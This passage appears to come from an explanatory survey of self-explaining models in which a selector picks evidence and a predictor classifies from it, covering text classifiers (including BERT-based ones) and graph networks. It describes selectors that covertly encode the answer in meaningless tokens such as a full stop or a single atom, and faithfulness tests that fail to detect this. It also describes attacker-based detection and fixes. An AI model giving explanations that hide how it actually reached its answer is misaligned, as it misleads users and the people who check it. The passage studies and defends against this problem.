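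A2R escaped in most cases but still selected the wrong sentence quite often, and in the third row it failed completely. The researchers repeated that run with λ = 0, which in theory removes interlocking, and it failed again. They suspect that the predictor had become so confident during pretraining that its gradients almost vanished. Users could not have detected these failures from accuracy alone. With the planted punctuation, the 2016 model rated the palate correctly in 82.0% of reviews while selecting the wrong sentence every time, and A2R rated it correctly in 83.6%.

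Without sabotage, the gains were smaller. F1 rose from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate and from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell, and stayed at about 73 for appearance, where the 2016 model hadn't shown signs of interlocking. On film reviews, F1 rose from 24.1 to 34.9. A2R makes it easier for the selector to find good evidence, but nothing in its objective prevents the selector from encoding the answer. The second predictor uses the selector's weights directly, and these could also encode the answer.

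### Correlations that the selector adds to clean data

Liu and colleagues argue that a selector can create a false clue in data that contain none, without the bad start that interlocking needs or any planted punctuation. Suppose that 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain a full stop, so its presence doesn't help predict the label. If the selector happens to pass on only the full stop from 80 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones, 80% of those selections come from positive reviews. The predictor learns this association, which reinforces the selector's choices, and the imbalance grows. In Puli and colleagues' terms, the label depends on the selection even though it doesn't depend on the value.

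Liu and colleagues tested a selector that had learned only to keep about 10% of the text and had no reason to choose informative words. A predictor trained on its selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts was right only about 58% of the time when given the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments held little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to use meaningless patterns.

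The experiment shows that a predictor can reward a selector for nearly worthless words during training, which is enough to start the process. But the 95% did not carry over to reviews outside the training set, which suggests that the predictor had memorised fragments. The second predictor had not been trained on texts with 90% of the words missing, so its poor result may partly reflect the unfamiliar input.

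The detection method is more convincing. Liu and colleagues add an attacker, a second selector that searches each text for words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and make the predictor answer "positive". The attacker succeeded very often against the 2016 model on beer reviews.

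The same attacker is also used to fix the problem. Whenever it finds such words, training pushes the predictor towards an answer of 50% for each class. The predictor might then unlearn the meaning of "bland", because many positive reviews contain honest complaints, which the attacker will also find. Liu and colleagues reply that words of praise occur at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. If a word of praise came up equally often in both, the training target would be 100% positive half the time and 50% the other half, and the predictor would settle at 75%. If the word came up only a fifth as often in negative reviews, the predictor would settle at about 92%.

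The same arithmetic applies to the full stop. It occurs in every review, so the attacker can always find it, and the predictor's confidence would settle at 75%. The remedy therefore makes the code less effective than real praise, so training favours a switch to praise, but it doesn't eliminate the code immediately.

After this training, the attacker succeeded about half the time, about as often as it would against a predictor that answered at random on the attacker's selections. The selector's agreement with human selections, measured by F1, also rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points in all nine combinations of three beer tasks and three selection lengths. Each of these results comes from a single random seed, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall gain because F1 rose in every setting.

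### Stronger language models, worse selections

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that replacing the small recurrent networks of earlier designs with BERT made the selectors worse, even though BERT is better at reading text. For the smell of beers, the F1 of the 2016 model was 41.8 with a one-layer recurrent network, 44.9 with three layers and 32.0 with BERT. Three of the later designs meant to stop selectors from encoding the answer also did worse with BERT.

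Yuan and colleagues also counted how often the model gave the right answer for no visible reason. A test review counted if the prediction was correct, the selection included at most 20% of the words people had marked, and punctuation and small words such as "the" and "of" made up a minimum share of the selected words. With a minimum share of 30%, 47.7% of the test reviews qualified, but this fell to 12.4% with a minimum of 50%. The second figure is more informative because such words may well make up at least 30% of any passage in ordinary English. The model had been trained normally, without any sabotage.

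They blame the way BERT builds its internal vectors. Each layer mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, and by the last layer the vectors within one text are much more alike. This makes it hard for a selector to distinguish "excellent" from the comma beside it, because both vectors represent the review as a whole. Their model, PLMR, uses the earlier layers for selecting and the later ones for predicting, and removes irrelevant words along the way. They report F1 scores up to 17 points higher than earlier designs with pretrained language models, and up to 9 points higher than those with recurrent networks.

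### Graphs that explain themselves with a subgraph

The same two-part design exists for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. A graph neural network updates each node's vector several times with information from its neighbours. In a self-explaining version, a selector chooses some of the nodes or edges, and a predictor classifies the graph from this subgraph.

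On graphs, as with text, high accuracy is little evidence that the explanation is good. Liu and colleagues also tested the 2016 design on BA2Motifs, a set of artificial graphs in which a small planted pattern determines the class. It classified 95.2% of the graphs correctly, but only 36.5% of what it selected belonged to the pattern. Random selection would give roughly 20%, so the selector had found part of the pattern, which may have been all the predictor needed. Training with the attacker raised F1 from 36.4 to 40.0, averaged over five runs. On a second graph dataset, F1 rose from 43.2 to 44.6, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

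Azzolin and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, find that self-explaining graph networks can reach the lowest possible expected error while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels. They also find that most measures of faithfulness fail to detect this.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a certain ring of atoms makes a molecule toxic, and every molecule in the data contains carbon and hydrogen. The selector detects the ring, then passes on a single carbon atom if the molecule is toxic and a single hydrogen atom if it is harmless. The predictor is always right, but the only explanation the chemist sees for a toxic molecule is "carbon". A test that keeps the carbon atom, alters the rest of the molecule and reruns the predictor will get the same answer, so the explanation appears sufficient. Removing the carbon atom from the predictor's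 input will change the answer, so the explanation also appears necessary. A test would expose the code only if it broke the ring and ran the selector again, and a few random changes to a large molecule would often leave the ring intact.
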